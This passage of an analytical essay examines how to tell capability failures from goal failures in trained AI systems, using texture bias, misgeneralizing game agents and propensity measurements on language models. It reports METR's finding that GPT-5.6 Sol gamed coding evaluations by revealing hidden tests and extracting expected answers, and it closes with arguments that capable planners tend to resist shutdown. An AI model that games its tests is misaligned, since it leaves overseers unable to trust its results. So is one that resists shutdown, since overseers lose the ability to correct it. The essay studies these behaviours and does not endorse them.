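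The size of the jump from 34.0% to 81.4% depends on how strongly the new pictures discourage the use of texture, as well as on the original network's abilities. With stylised pictures only, a new last layer accounts for 12.6 of the 60 points gained, or about a fifth. With both kinds of picture, it accounts for 9.2 of 13.3 points, or about 70%, although the original network is the same. The jump is therefore an unreliable basis for saying that the network already had whatever a new last layer brings out, and lacked whatever requires retraining the earlier layers. The percentages are also uncertain, since Kim and colleagues found that some of the "texture" in the cue-conflict pictures contains shape information.

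The last layer is also a somewhat arbitrary place to divide a network, because an engineer could retrain the last two layers or the last ten. Kirichenko and colleagues cite later work by Lee and colleagues, who found that the best group of layers to retrain depends on the type of distribution shift.

In the bird experiment, a new last layer is enough to change which cue the network uses. In the digit-string experiment, the network doesn't encode the hard cue at all unless it already uses it. Texture bias falls between these cases. Some of it seems to be a preference, since reweighting existing features makes the network rely on shape more often. Some of it may be an inability, since reweighting falls far short of full training. We can't tell from these experiments how much of the bias is due to each.

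A better test would start with the ImageNet network, continue training all its weights on stylised pictures, and record its shape bias after every few hundred pictures. A quick rise followed by a long, slow climb would suggest that training first brought out an ability the network already had and then added a new one. If the shape bias rose steadily to 81%, no obvious point would separate the two.

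## Definitions of a goal, and the experiments with game-playing agents

The retraining experiments give evidence about whether a network could classify images by shape. To call its texture bias a preference, we also need to define what it means for a trained network to have a goal. Shah and colleagues define a goal as any task that the system already does well without tuning, which makes goals a subset of capabilities. Three other definitions distinguish more clearly between the two. Under the first, we infer the goal from behaviour. Under the second, we compare a description of the behaviour based on a goal with one based on a fixed rule. The third requires some part of the system to represent the goal. Most of the experiments relevant to these definitions use agents that play simple video games, where we can see an agent go skilfully to the wrong place.

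### The behavioural objective

A system's behavioural objective is the objective that its behaviour appears to optimise. More precisely, it is the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from unlimited observations of the system. This definition applies to any system, whatever is inside it, but makes it hard to separate failures of goal from failures of capability.

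If the inference assumes that the system acts optimally, it will find a reward function that makes everything the system does optimal in every situation, so the system can't fail at its own objective. When Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Under this assumption, its objective would include being near the top of the map whenever its view is upside down. Even a stone would count as optimal at staying where it is. All failures would then be classed as goal misgeneralization rather than capability misgeneralization.

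Scoring competence against the intended objective doesn't restore the distinction between failures of capability and failures of goal, because every failure of capability is also a failure of goal. An incapable system doesn't do what the intended objective requires, so its behavioural objective differs from the intended one.

If the inference instead allows for mistakes, the stuck agent may have been aiming for the spheres all along. But someone then has to decide which departures from a reward function are mistakes and which are signs of a different reward function, and behaviour doesn't settle this choice between planner and reward. Inferring the objective only from behaviour in training doesn't help either, because more than one objective fits that behaviour.

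One response is to place failures on a spectrum instead of drawing a sharp line, running from systems that do nothing coherent to systems that competently pursue a goal nobody wanted. Failures at the two ends still differ in how much harm they can do. This seems the right conclusion from the collapse of the behavioural objective, though it leaves open how to place a particular failure. Intuitively, a failure belongs near the goal end if a short objective predicts much of the system's behaviour. "Be near the top when the view is upside down" does not meet this test, because it predicts hardly anything beyond what the stuck agent was already doing.

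### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues turn this intuition into a calculation, using a test from earlier work on agency. The test compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in one run of a game. One explanation is an agent that pursues some reward function R. The other is a device d, a fixed rule that gives an action for each observation. The observer knows neither R nor d, and so averages over all of them:

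p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here η is the prior probability that the observer assigns to each reward function or device. A policy counts as goal-directed if p_agent is larger than p_device on average over its trajectories. A goal-directed policy that earns little of the intended reward has misgeneralized its goal. The observer can also infer the policy's probable goal, since the probability of a reward function R given the trajectory τ is proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R).

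The two explanations can be compared in a simplified case, a maze of 400 squares with only one shortest route between any two squares. Under the agent explanation, the system takes the shortest route to its goal, and each square is equally likely to be the goal, so a ten-move route that ends at the goal has a probability of 1/400. Under the device explanation, the system follows a list with one of four moves for each square, and all lists are equally likely, so the same route has a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. The route is about 2,600 times more probable under the agent explanation. For a three-move route, the device explanation is better because its probability of 1/64 is higher than 1/400. A goal is the better explanation when the route has enough moves that would otherwise be specified separately.

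Langosco and colleagues tried the test on a 20 × 20 grid. Their agents aim for a single square and sometimes make a random move, while their devices react only to the kind of square in front of them. A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation.

| Policy | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
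| Misdirected: goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Incapable: mostly wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly classifies the misdirected policy as an agent and the incapable one as a device. But the researchers generated the trajectories with simple rules, not trained policies. Their incapable policy moves at random until it crosses a path it has memorised, which is about the easiest kind of incompetence to recognise. The table shows that the formula works in clear cases.

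The test avoids the collapse by assuming that every goal is a single square and every mistake is a random slip. Because goals are single squares, no agent in the average has the goal of doing exactly what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann said that an observer has to supply assumptions of this kind. The test's assumptions exclude an agent that aims for one square but has a systematic flaw, such as always turning into the same dead end. The test would classify that agent as a device, or as an agent whose goal is the dead end.

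Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. For their video-game agents, they instead propose a plausible objective for each agent and check whether its behaviour fits that objective.

### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and scores 10 points for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so memorising a few sequences of moves doesn't help. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

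Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Their agents scored nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible, so they probably got any coins by chance. In the original experiment, the agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, which suggests that the coin influenced them a little.

The agents kept their skill at getting through levels and used it to reach the right-hand end every time, so it is natural to say that they had the wrong goal. We could also say that they lacked a capability, because they never learned to go to a coin wherever it is. Both descriptions are true, and which one we prefer depends on how finely we divide up skills. The goal description is more useful for prediction. If we know that an agent heads for the right-hand end, we can predict where it will go in a new level, which we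 couldn't do if we knew only that it can't pursue coins.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, about 2,000 of 100,000, greatly improved the results. But those agents met the random coins from the start of their training, so the improvement doesn't show that agents trained without them were already close to being able to pursue coins. To measure capability as Shah and colleagues define it, one would have to take an agent that already runs past coins and see how much further training it needs to start collecting them.

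In other games, the learned goal was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the agent still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. The agent found the cheese more often when this region was larger, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This is harder to explain by underdetermination alone, because the cheese was not always in the corner in these training mazes.

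Shah and colleagues built a game in which an agent earns reward for apples and can pick up shields against monsters. They trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After destroying the monsters, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The researchers place its goal in the middle of a spectrum from always preferring shields to preferring them only while there are monsters. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

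A single action can also show both kinds of failure. In another game used by Langosco and colleagues, keys open chests and only opening chests earns reward. The researchers trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Collecting keys looks like a misgeneralized goal. But the game shows the agent's collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those. It was still pursuing keys, but it had also failed to learn that the keys in the corner aren't in the maze.

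### The yellow gem and the red line

The closest parallel to texture bias is the maze agent that learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The line was placed at random in each training maze, so the agent could not rely on its location. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem.

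This is a cue-conflict test, and the result has the same form as shape bias. Yet texture bias is used as evidence that capabilities are underdetermined, and the gem as an example of a misgeneralized goal. One difference is that the classifier is given both cues in one object while the agent chooses between two objects, but this hardly explains why one result should count as an inability and the other as a wrong goal.

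The agent's choice can be explained in the same two ways. It may be able to tell a line from a gem but go by colour when shape and colour conflict. Or it may never have learned to tell them apart, because the training mazes contained only one such object and going to the yellow thing was always enough.

More trials would only partly help. If the agent had to choose between a yellow line and a yellow gem and mostly went to the line, that would show it can use shape, and its choice of the gem over the red line would look like a preference for colour. If it went to each equally often, it might be unable to tell them apart, or it might be able to but have a goal that doesn't depend on the difference. As with silhouettes and classifiers, success would be better evidence that an ability is present than failure would be that it is absent.

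The partner-following agent from Shah and colleagues' paper raises a similar doubt. Most of their examples were designed to fail, but this agent came from another group's project, which gave it the side task of predicting where its partner was without rewarding it for following. Shah and colleagues point out that the agent could in principle have noticed its mistake from the penalties. But its training partners were reliable, so it may never have learned to use penalties to correct a partner's route. In that case, it followed the wrong partner partly because it lacked a capability. The project's researchers suggested training with a wider range of partners, which would make following a partner a poor strategy and also give the agent a chance to learn to manage without following.

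### Whether reinforcement learning separates the two

In reinforcement learning, Langosco and colleagues tie capabilities to understanding the environment's dynamics, meaning what happens after each action, and goals to understanding the reward function. They illustrate the difficulty of separating the two in supervised learning with the dispute over adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a classifier. Some researchers see these as a defect in the classifier, and others as a sign that it uses cues that predict the label but that people don't notice.

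A game's program has separate rules for what happens and for what earns points. A trained policy maps pixels to button presses, and training doesn't require it to keep the two kinds of knowledge apart. Classifying failures by which kind of knowledge is wrong also has odd results. An agent that went to the wrong object because it couldn't see colour would count as having a wrong goal, because which object earns the reward is a fact about the reward function. An image classifier, treated as an agent whose only action is to name a label, has no dynamics to learn, so all its mistakes would count as failures of goal.

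Shah and colleagues' classification seems to conflict with this criterion in one of their examples. In a small grid world, an agent earns a point for each tree it chops. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, and hardly at all when none are left. The agent learns continuously, without separate phases of training and testing. It moves at random at first, gets better at chopping, and usually cuts down every tree. It then earns almost nothing for a long time, until it learns to leave some trees standing.

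Shah and colleagues view this as goal misgeneralization, with the agent pursuing the goal of chopping trees as fast as possible instead of sustainably. But regrowth is part of the environment's dynamics, so if the agent cut down the trees because it hadn't yet learned how they grow back, it lacked a capability by Langosco and colleagues' criterion. The slow recovery also makes it less certain that the agent met Shah and colleagues' own condition that a little tuning would have been enough for it to do the intended task.

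The same example shows that an agent's abilities affect which goals training can distinguish. While the agent was bad at chopping, getting better at it served both goals. The goals required different behaviour only once the agent could chop fast enough to run out of trees.

Even so, the game experiments have an advantage over image classification. The maze agent has to follow corridors and avoid dead ends whether it is heading for the gem or the line, so we can check that it still has those skills without first deciding which object it should go to. A classifier only outputs a single label, so there is little else to check.

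This advantage comes from having many steps to observe, and doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model from 2021, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as *x* + *y* − 3, by asking a user for their values. The model did well on new expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it tended to ask what 6 was before it answered. It was evidently able to ask for values and add them, so "ask at least one question, then answer" is a plausible description of its goal, though nobody had trained it on this task by reinforcement learning.

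The advantage also doesn't extend to every skill that might matter. The maze agent's route is evidence that it can navigate, but not that it can recognise a line, and the comparison with texture bias depends on the second ability. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, argues that outside such games a wrong goal may often lead to a failure of capability. For example, the skin-lesion classifier that relied on rulers will do badly on more varied pictures, and we can't tell from its poor results alone whether the failure is one of goal or capability.

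### Goals represented inside the system

Hadshar also objects that all the examples so far show goal misgeneralization only in behaviour, and that an agent may be following a wrong rule of thumb instead. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that runs to the right-hand end could have reaching that end as its goal, or it could have a habit of moving right combined with good reflexes.

Under Ngo and colleagues' definition, which excludes mere habits, a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their example is PlaNet, an agent made up of several learned models. One estimates the current state from the agent's observations. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a reward model predicts the reward in each state. To choose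 an action, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each one leads, adds up the predicted rewards, and searches for better sequences near the best ones.

In a system like PlaNet, which uses one model to predict outcomes and a separate reward model to rate them, the boundary between capability and goal lies between the two models. An engineer can find out whether a failure came from bad predictions or bad ratings by replacing one model and keeping the other. Ngo and colleagues add that the reward model's contents count as goals only if it has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, and that it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned.

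Suppose a system built like PlaNet was supposed to find yellow lines but went to yellow gems. If the model that estimates the current state records the object's colour but not its shape, the reward model cannot rate lines above gems, and it seems natural to blame perception, which is a capability. If the state includes the shape but the reward model does not use it, the fault is in the goal. To tell these cases apart, an engineer could keep the state estimates fixed and train a new reward model on examples that separate lines from gems. This is almost the same experiment as giving a classifier a new last layer, and it has the same weakness: the new part may learn to construct the shape from partial information that the old one couldn't have used.

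The definition is harder to apply to a policy that is one network with no separate parts, and Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far such policies plan towards internal goals. They list evidence that networks can learn some of the abilities this planning needs. In a simple car-racing game, a network not trained to make predictions learned to predict the results of its actions. Other networks, trained to navigate, contained representations that helped them plan routes in unfamiliar surroundings. But the definition also requires a network to represent outcomes it favours and choose its actions by them.

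An experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how a search for the goal inside an agent can go wrong. Their CoinRun agents have two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the reward still to come. Both use the same learned visual features. The actor learns from the critic's estimates during training, so the critic looks like a good place to search for the goal.

The researchers measured the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They were highest when the agent was just to the left of the end wall, where the coin had been in training. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor's behavior had matched the critic's estimates, the agent would have stopped at the wall or returned to it after passing through.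 Instead, the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

The agent's critic seems to assign a high value to being at the wall, while its actor moves right, and neither favours the coin. Inferring the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have led to the wrong prediction of its behaviour. Probes have a similar problem, because finding a representation doesn't show that behaviour depends on it. Under Ngo and colleagues' definition, the critic's valuation isn't the agent's goal, because the agent doesn't use it to choose actions.

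The experiment also gives some evidence that the actor had information about the wall but ignored it. The critic's estimates seem to respond to the wall, and the actor uses the same visual features. But the experiment doesn't show whether moving right is a goal or a habit. In training, reaching the coin ended the level, so the agent had never been beyond the wall and had no chance to learn what to do there.

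### A remedy for both failures

Some planning agents generate their own targets, which are states they try to reach on the way to a reward. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), studies what happens when such an agent generates a target it can't reach. In one of the games, the agent must find a sword and a shield before it fights a monster, and it can't drop either one. An agent that already holds the sword may make a plan that looks good but can't be carried out, because it passes through a state in which the agent has only the shield.

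Zhao adds a component that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a target and rejects targets it estimates to be unreachable. The component is trained on the agent's play. After each move, its estimate for the old state shifts towards its estimate for the new state plus one, and the distance counts as infinite if the episode ends before the agent reaches the target. The training examples include targets the agent generated as well as states it reached, because reached states alone would provide no examples of impossible targets. Zhao reports fewer misguided plans and better performance in several kinds of agent.

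He argues that the method reduces both kinds of failure. Judging whether a target is within reach requires understanding what the agent can do, so better judgements are a gain in capability. They also make the agent less likely to pursue a bad target, which he counts as a reduction in goal misgeneralization. This is an argument about why the method works, rather than a separate measurement of each effect.

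Even if one change improves both, there may still be a boundary between them, since two different faults can have a common cause. But the second fault may not be a fault in the agent's goal. The agent's final aim, beating the monster, stays the same while its choice of intermediate targets improves, and its original mistake was a false belief about which states it could reach. By Langosco and colleagues' criterion, that is a misunderstanding of the dynamics, so both of Zhao's improvements would be gains in capability. Someone who counts every target an agent pursues as one of its goals will agree with Zhao instead. One could measure the two effects separately by counting how often the agent commits to a target it can't reach and how often it fails to reach a target it could have reached.

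## Measurements on language models

Evaluators of language models have mostly measured capabilities, meaning what a system can do. Some now also measure propensities, meaning what it tends to do, so they need a way to tell the two apart in test results.

### Thresholds and bands

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference as an equation. They start from a standard model in educational testing, which gives each test taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

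P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 when x is 0, so a test taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Greater ability never lowers the chance of success, and the number a determines how quickly that chance rises around the point where ability equals difficulty.

With a propensity, too much can do as much harm as too little. A very cautious system turns down good bets, and a reckless one accepts bad ones. So each question gets a band with a lower edge b_l and an upper edge b_u, and a system is likely to succeed only if its propensity θ is inside the band:

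P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

One σ falls towards 0 when θ is too low, and the other when θ is too high. Multiplying them makes the probability of success too low even in the middle of a band, especially a narrow one, and the factor A corrects for this. With a = 1 and no correction, a system in the middle of a band from 0 to 1 would succeed only 39% of the time, compared with 91% for a band from −2 to 4. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues increase a for narrow bands and choose A so that success is certain in the middle of any band and close to 50% at its edges.

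Their example is a system that must pick the pot with more money but may prefer red or blue. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red makes the system fail. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly. A wider range of preferences therefore leads to the correct choice in the second case, but a system that prefers blue gets both right.

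As the upper edge b_u goes to infinity, the second σ and the factor A both go to 1, leaving the capability equation. The capability model is therefore a special case of the propensity model.

### Whether the limit makes it a matter of degree

The existence of a limit doesn't settle whether capabilities and propensities differ in kind. A straight line is the limit of larger and larger circles, but unlike them it isn't a closed curve. Similarly, "more is never worse" is either true or false of a quantity, and a single task where more is worse makes it false.

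A distant edge is nearly impossible to detect in practice. With a = 1 and an upper edge at 10, the second σ lowers the success of a system at θ = 3 by less than 0.1%.

The two questions about pots also show that an evaluator can't tell from a single task whether something is a propensity. Neither question has an edge on the blue side, because the blue pot is fuller in both and even an extreme preference for blue leads to the fuller pot. On these questions alone, preferring blue looks like an ability. An evaluator would find the other edge only by adding a question in which the red pot holds more. So whether a quantity counts as a capability depends on which tasks the evaluator includes and which answers count as right.

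Even an improvement in perception can fail the "never worse" condition. In the noisy toy model from earlier, models A and B weight the cues identically, but B's shape reading has less noise. When the cues conflict, A answers by shape 25% of the time and B only 23%. If shape is the right answer, B does slightly worse despite its more accurate shape reading, because less noise makes it follow texture more reliably. We could limit the condition to systems that use the added ability for the task, but then we would need to know what a system aims at before we could say what its capabilities are.

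### How much propensities add

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and ten openly available models from six families. They measured four propensities: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about). For each propensity, they used about 350 easy multiple-choice questions, so that a wrong answer would more likely reflect a bias than a lack of ability. GPT-4.1 estimated each question's band on a scale from −3 to +3.

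The researchers then used prompts to push each model to seven levels of each propensity, from an absolute preference in one direction to an absolute preference in the other, and estimated θ from the answers. For most models and propensities, the correlation between the prompted level and the estimated θ was at least 0.9. Llama 3.2, a small model, was one of the exceptions. It stayed on the cautious side of the ultracrepidarianism scale even when prompted to overreach. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues say that it either couldn't follow the prompt or resisted it, so the result could again reflect either inability or preference.

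The researchers tested whether propensities help to predict success, using 360 questions about short texts, half of which can't be answered from the text. They trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right, based on ratings of what each question demands. The ratings covered 18 capabilities, with or without the propensity bands. The table gives averages over the models. The score is the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen success as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

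| Level of ultracrepidarianism in the prompt | Capabilities only | With ultracrepidarianism | With all four propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.689 |
| 0 | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| +2 | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

Adding propensities to capabilities improved predictions by at most 0.02 on questions where a habit of overreaching should matter a lot. On six public benchmarks not designed around a propensity, adding propensities made no clear difference when the program had trained on questions from the same benchmarks (a gain of 0.0015). When it had to predict results on a benchmark it hadn't trained on, the gain was 0.019, with improvements for ten of the twelve models. The researchers claim that capabilities and propensities together predict better than either alone, but they give no results for propensities alone.

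These gains suggest that the propensity bands contain information that the 18 capability ratings lack. A nineteenth capability might have added as much, so the gains aren't evidence that propensities differ in kind from capabilities. The two sets of ratings also overlap in what they describe. One of the 18 capabilities is recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. If a model answers a question whose answer isn't in the text, it may have failed to detect that the answer is missing, or it may have detected this and answered anyway.

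Several of the same researchers have since released a much larger set of scales. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power, agreeableness and respect for tradition. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 questions, each with an intended band, and GPT-5.1 assigned each question a band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and both edges were within one level of the intended edges for 83.2%.

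The overall agreement figures don't show that GPT-5.1 could judge how strong a bias each question tolerates. The questions use six intended bands in equal numbers. Three run from −3 up to 0, +1 or +2, and the other three run from −2, −1 or 0 up to +3. If a rater could tell only which direction of bias a question penalises, and always chose the middle of the three bands for that direction, it would match the intended band exactly on 33% of questions and be within one level on the rest.

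Romero and colleagues haven't yet used the battery to estimate any model's propensities. They invite others to add missing propensities, such as creativity and curiosity, but warn that a candidate "may end up being a capability instead".

### A capability figure that depends on how cheating counts

Where we draw the boundary can also change the main result of a capability test. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the estimate comes from over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. If we treat the time a task takes a person as its difficulty b, the time horizon corresponds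 to the ability θ in the capability equation, since the chance of success is 50% when θ equals b.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some runs the model submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed the hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on how these runs count:

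| Cheating runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What this assumes about ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model couldn't have done the task honestly |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done as well in those runs as in its honest ones |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model could have done the task honestly, or passing the test is all that matters |

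Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly three times and passes by cheating five times. These same ten runs give a success rate of 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if we discard the runs with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is a sensible way to measure how often a model completes a task within the rules, which matters to anyone who wants to give it work. As a measure of ability, it has the same problem as counting every texture answer as an inability to recognise shape, because a model that took a shortcut gets no credit even if it could have solved the task. Getting better at finding exploits can also lower a model's score, so that ability would not pass the "never worse" condition either.

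Counting cheating as success has the opposite problem. Finding a hidden test suite takes skill, but it's a different skill from writing the required program.

Discarding the cheating runs is close to Harding and Sharadin's approach of judging a model only by outputs in which it was trying to do the task. But a model may cheat mostly on tasks that it can't do honestly, and then its remaining runs make it look too capable. Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is partly why the interval is so wide.

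METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

A better test would remove the exploits and rerun the same tasks. If the model then solved them honestly, its earlier cheating would look like a preference for an easier route, and if it failed, it probably lacked the ability. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat, so evaluators could reword them to get more honest runs.

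### How much of an ability a model uses

Another option is to measure an ability separately and then see how much of it a model uses in a larger task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They calculate it as

goal-directedness = (R − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

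where R is the model's average result, R_random is the average result of acting at random, and R_able is the best average result that its abilities would allow. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. If random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model achieves 17 cm, it scores 2/3. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

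In one of their tasks, a model gets three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The model can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. For a block 10 cm high, averaging nine readings reduces the typical error from 1 cm to about 0.3 cm.

To estimate R_able, the researchers asked the model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times, adding similar errors to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that looked tallest. If the model's real towers were shorter than the simulated ones, it wasn't using its full ability to measure.

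Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all from early 2025 or before. None clearly reached full goal-directedness on the tower task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below what its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests the goal-directedness score measures something stable about them.

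This is probably the work on language models that most clearly separates a capability from its use, but it assumes, among other things, that a model's result on the small task shows its full ability. If the model made little effort there too, the researchers would underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. A model can also withhold an ability during a test.

Another assumption is that combining the parts isn't itself an ability. A model that measures well when asked but doesn't realise that a good tower needs careful measurements has a gap in its planning. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although in three of the four main tasks some needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. The researchers also ruled out text length as an explanation for the worse measurements.

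The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, so a low score doesn't mean that a model has no goal. Developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early may be competently pursuing a different goal.

Like the shape-only test that separated models A and B, this method estimates ability from behaviour. Both would therefore give A and C the same score, even though C contains a good shape reading.

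### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate failures by repetition. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 and a model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time both have an average squared error of 9, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of total error that comes from variance. They associate bias with consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and variance with failures that serve no objective, which they compare to industrial accidents.

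One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was not only because harder questions need more reasoning, since the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

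Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger models. On the hardest questions, its share stayed the same or grew with model size, though this trend was noisy. The variance share can grow even when a model's answers vary less. For example, if bias² falls from 5 to 1 and variance falls from 5 to 2, the variance share rises from 50% to 67%.

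Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps. This would reverse the asymmetry claim, since the goal would be learned before the capability. But the tests didn't include cases where that objective conflicted with another that fit the training examples equally well.

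The other tasks have a similar limitation. The split requires a known right answer, so most of the tasks are exam questions and programming problems that automatic tests can check. Hägele and colleagues believe that on their tasks there was no meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. Where there is such a gap, they expect bias to dominate as models become more capable. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how often models would pursue wrong goals when training rewards the wrong thing.

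### Whether a consistent error must be a goal

An error can be consistent for reasons that have nothing to do with a goal. For example, most of Codex's wrong programs for testing prime numbers counted 1 as a prime. A gap in what Codex had learned explains this mistake just as well as a goal of making 1 prime, which would be odd to attribute to it.

An ordinary image classifier gives the same answer every time it sees the same picture, so if we ran it repeatedly on each picture, all its errors would count as bias. This includes its failures on silhouettes, which may well come from an inability to use shape.

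The noisy models A and B each give varying answers to the same picture, so splitting their error into bias and variance can be informative. Suppose the right answer is the shape, and we record a shape answer as +1 and a texture answer as −1. Model A answers by texture 75% of the time, so its average answer is −0.5. Its bias² is (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25 and its variance is 0.75, so variance makes up 25% of its error. Variance makes up 23% of model B's error. Bias therefore accounts for most of the error in both models, although only A is bad at recognizing shape, so the split doesn't distinguish an inability from a preference here.

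Inconsistent errors don't rule out a goal either. If a model cheats in half its attempts at a task and works honestly in the rest, its results may vary a lot, and much of this would count as variance in the bias-variance split. But each attempt to cheat may be skilful and aimed at passing.

A consistent error is a reason to look for a goal, but we need other evidence to tell whether there is one. Researchers could get some of it with Everitt and colleagues' method, by taking the tasks that a model consistently gets wrong, testing the abilities each requires separately, and calculating how well the model would do if it used them fully. If the model should have succeeded, the error is more likely to reflect a preference. If it also did badly on the separate tests, inability would be the simpler explanation, unless the model was holding back on those tests too.

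## Whether capabilities and goals are underdetermined in different ways

Tests on a finished model can at best show whether a particular error looks like an inability or a preference. The asymmetry claim is about training in general, and its defenders support it mainly with arguments about what corrects a learner's mistakes.

### What corrects a mistake

Yudkowsky argues that experience corrects a learner's false beliefs but not a wrong goal that scores well. If the learner wrongly expects a bridge to hold, its plan fails regardless of what the bridge was for. He also thinks that a fairly simple structure underlies all effective thinking, so a system that has learned this structure can solve problems very different from those it was trained on. He sees no comparably simple structure underlying good values.

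Soares goes beyond underdetermination, claiming that gains in capability tend to break the good behaviour that training put in. Being shut down interferes with almost any plan, so a trained habit of allowing shutdown conflicts with the rest of what a good planner learns.

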